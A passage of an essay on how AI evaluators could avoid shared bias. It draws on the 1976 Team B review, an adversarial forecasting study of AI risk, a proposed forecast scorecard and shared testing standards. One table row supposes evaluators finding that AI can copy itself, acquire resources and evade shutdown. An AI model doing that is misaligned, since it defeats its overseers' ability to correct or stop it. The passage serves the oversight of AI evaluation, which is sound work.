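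An evaluator would therefore do better to invite someone who already thinks its conclusion is wrong than to assign a colleague to argue against it. For METR, that could be a researcher who believes that tests badly understate what models can do, or one who believes they badly overstate it. Such people are harder to find if an evaluator recruits from a small community whose members mostly agree.

### Team B

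In 1976, the American government gave outside experts access to the same secret data as its own analysts and asked whether the data could support different conclusions about Soviet nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had pressed for this because it thought the official estimates were too low. It had some reason to think so, because for five years in the 1960s the estimates had said that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles and bombers, which it later exceeded.

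Two of the outside panels studied technical questions. The other, led by Richard Pipes of Harvard, studied Soviet objectives and became known as Team B. It concluded that Soviet leaders might expect to gain enough military superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

Garthoff writes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong, and that its corrections always made the threat look larger. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B found no intelligence that the Soviet Union was developing a new method of detecting submarines and considered this ominous, much as analysts later treated the lack of evidence in Iraq. It also denied that the Soviet economy was limiting the growth of strategic forces, when Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending. Garthoff's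 judgments call for some caution because the CIA, whose work Team B had attacked, published his history, but any bias of his would not change the number of bombers.

Team B made a mistake similar to the overshooting forecast's. Its members were correcting an underestimate from the 1960s, but by the mid-1970s the official estimates were already more likely to exaggerate the threat.

In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside review in principle, but objected that Team B's members represented only one segment of opinion and that this had predetermined the result. Garbled, one-sided leaks to the press further reduced the value of the exercise. The committee thought the technical panels had been the most useful part, because both sides had learned from each other.

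Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the panel's membership. He argued that the government had to choose people who disagreed with the official estimates to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. He had a point, since a balanced panel might have reproduced the official view. But if everyone on a panel already believes that the danger is greater than the official estimate implies, a report reaching that conclusion is hardly evidence for it. The government could have learned more by also commissioning a team that expected less danger.

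Another senator, Malcolm Wallop, complained that the committee had refused to judge which side was right. He supported Team B, whose forecasts turned out to be poor, but his objection was sound because the committee could praise a panel's discussions without knowing whether those discussions had made anyone's estimates more accurate.

Team B still has defenders. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a declassified memo, agreed that analysts had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives, but called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted parts of the report and argued that some of the failings it identified persist. A critic can find a real weakness in someone's reasoning and still make worse forecasts. Any outside team that challenges an AI evaluator should therefore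 have to register its own probabilities as well as criticise the evaluator's.

Competition also did not correct some errors. The Senate committee found that the official estimate and the Team B report both focused on military hardware and paid too little attention to the rest of the world. Ten years later, the Soviet Union was growing weaker and its new leader was urging disarmament.

### Asking opponents what would change their minds

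Opponents can also work together by agreeing in advance on what evidence would settle their dispute. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts in the field, and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, had suggested some of them.

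For eight weeks, the participants read background material, held video calls and argued online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions did not cause all of this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

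The participants also forecast events that might happen by 2030 and said how each would affect their estimates of catastrophic risk. The table gives each group's median estimate if the event happens and if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 0.10% | 25% | 22.8% |
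| The median superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1% | 0.02% | 28% | 16.7% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 0.10% | 0.10% | 6% | 32.4% |
| The American government requires testing before AI systems are released | 0.10% | 0.10% | 21% | 21% |

The finding by METR or a similar group was the event most likely to bring the two sides closer, but the institute expected it to close only about 5% of the gap. Both groups thought it unlikely, with a median probability of 1% among the sceptics and 25% among the concerned. If it happened, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophic risk would rise tenfold, while the concerned group's would stay about the same. If it had not happened by 2030, the concerned group would become slightly less worried.

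This gives evaluators a heavy responsibility. If AI had these abilities but the tests missed them, the sceptics would wrongly stay reassured and the concerned group would wrongly become less worried.

Each group would also learn a lot if people it already trusted changed their minds. The sceptics would not change their estimates at all if the safety researchers became less worried. If each person waits for like-minded colleagues to change their minds first, a shared error can last a long time.

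The exact figures are not reliable, because there were only 22 participants and they spent about ten minutes on most of these forecasts. The project also could not have exposed a belief that both sides shared. The median participants in both groups were about 90% sure that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, so neither side had much reason to challenge the other about it. But an evaluator and a company could use the same approach by each writing down, before a test, what result would change its mind. That would take a day or two and make it harder for either to explain away the result.

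### Who could keep a common scorecard

Most of these remedies would be easier to judge if several evaluators forecast the same events, because someone could then check whether the whole field leans one way. For example, suppose the evaluators' median forecast were too low on 15 of 20 independent questions. Chance alone would make it too low on 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

A government safety institute could run a scorecard that grades forecasts. It could see confidential evidence, and its staff would understand the tests. But an institute that tests models would be grading its own forecasts alongside everyone else's, and its government might have an interest in the results.

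The international network of ten governments and institutes could spread the practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says that the network's members agree on the need for clear objectives, repeatable methods and estimates of uncertainty. It does not list scoring forecasts against outcomes among the points of agreement. The members have discussed templates for evaluators' reports but have not agreed on how flexible they should be. These templates could include a space for dated probabilities. METR and Apollo Research are not members, so the network would have to persuade them to take part.

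An outside forecasting body would have the most relevant experience and no tests of its own to defend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, scored a public survey in a similar way, and the groups have opened another for 2026. Forecasting organisations also know how easily a scoreboard can mislead. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses an AI system that scored 0.108 on past questions, against a superforecaster median of 0.111. But some of the answers may have leaked into the system's search results, and a later live test on 64 prediction markets was too small to show whether the system was better than the market. A scorecard for evaluators should therefore use only questions about the future and not rank anyone for several years.

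It is probably best to divide the work. A forecasting body could write the questions and calculate the scores, while a safety institute settles the questions that depend on confidential evidence and publishes only the outcomes. A scorecard based only on public evidence would mostly cover benchmark scores and product releases, so an evaluator could earn an excellent record without its judgments about danger ever being tested.

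The scores would be hard to compare because access is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum writes that developers choose when to bring in outside assessors and how deeply to involve them. An evaluator that receives more information should forecast better, so a low score might reflect a company's decision to limit access. One remedy is to compare evaluators only on questions they have all answered and to publish what each was allowed to see. But a company could still use the scorecard to pick the evaluator that usually forecasts the least danger.

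Fear of embarrassment might also lead evaluators to refuse to take part, answer only easy questions, or stay close to everyone else's forecasts so that they could not look much worse. Copying one another would remove the independence that makes a group of forecasts useful. Evaluators could prevent copying by submitting their forecasts before seeing anyone else's.

For the first few years, the organiser could also publish results only for the whole group and give each evaluator its own score privately. This would protect a young organisation from bad luck, and the group's results would still reveal a shared bias. But officials could not yet use the scorecard to decide which evaluator to trust. The organiser would also need to publish the name of every member so that none could quietly leave after a bad year.

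### What shared standards would gain and lose

Evaluators need to answer the same questions for a scorecard, but they can use different methods. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the lack of technical standards makes assessments hard to compare. Standards would also stop evaluators from making careless mistakes that others have already learned to avoid, but any flaw in a standard would affect every evaluator who used it.

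Suppose five evaluators estimate a model's time horizon, each with its own method. Each method typically has a bias of two hours, in an unpredictable direction, and a random error of three hours. The evaluators then all adopt one standard method. This reduces the typical random error to one hour, but the typical bias is still two hours, and all five now share it.

| | Five different methods | One standard method |
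|---|---|---|
| Typical error of a single report | 3.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Typical error of the average of five reports | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Typical spread between reports | 3.6 hours | 1.0 hour |

The standard helps someone who reads only one report but hurts someone who reads all five, who will probably also feel more confident because the reports agree so closely. The standard would improve the average too if its bias were below about 1.5 hours, which is possible if the evaluators build it from their best methods. But they could not easily check this once everyone stopped using the alternatives.

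Evaluators can get most of the benefit by standardising how they report results, including the model version, computing budget, probabilities and dates. They could also all run the same small set of tasks, which would make their results comparable and reveal careless mistakes. They could spend the rest of their testing time on methods that other evaluators do not use.
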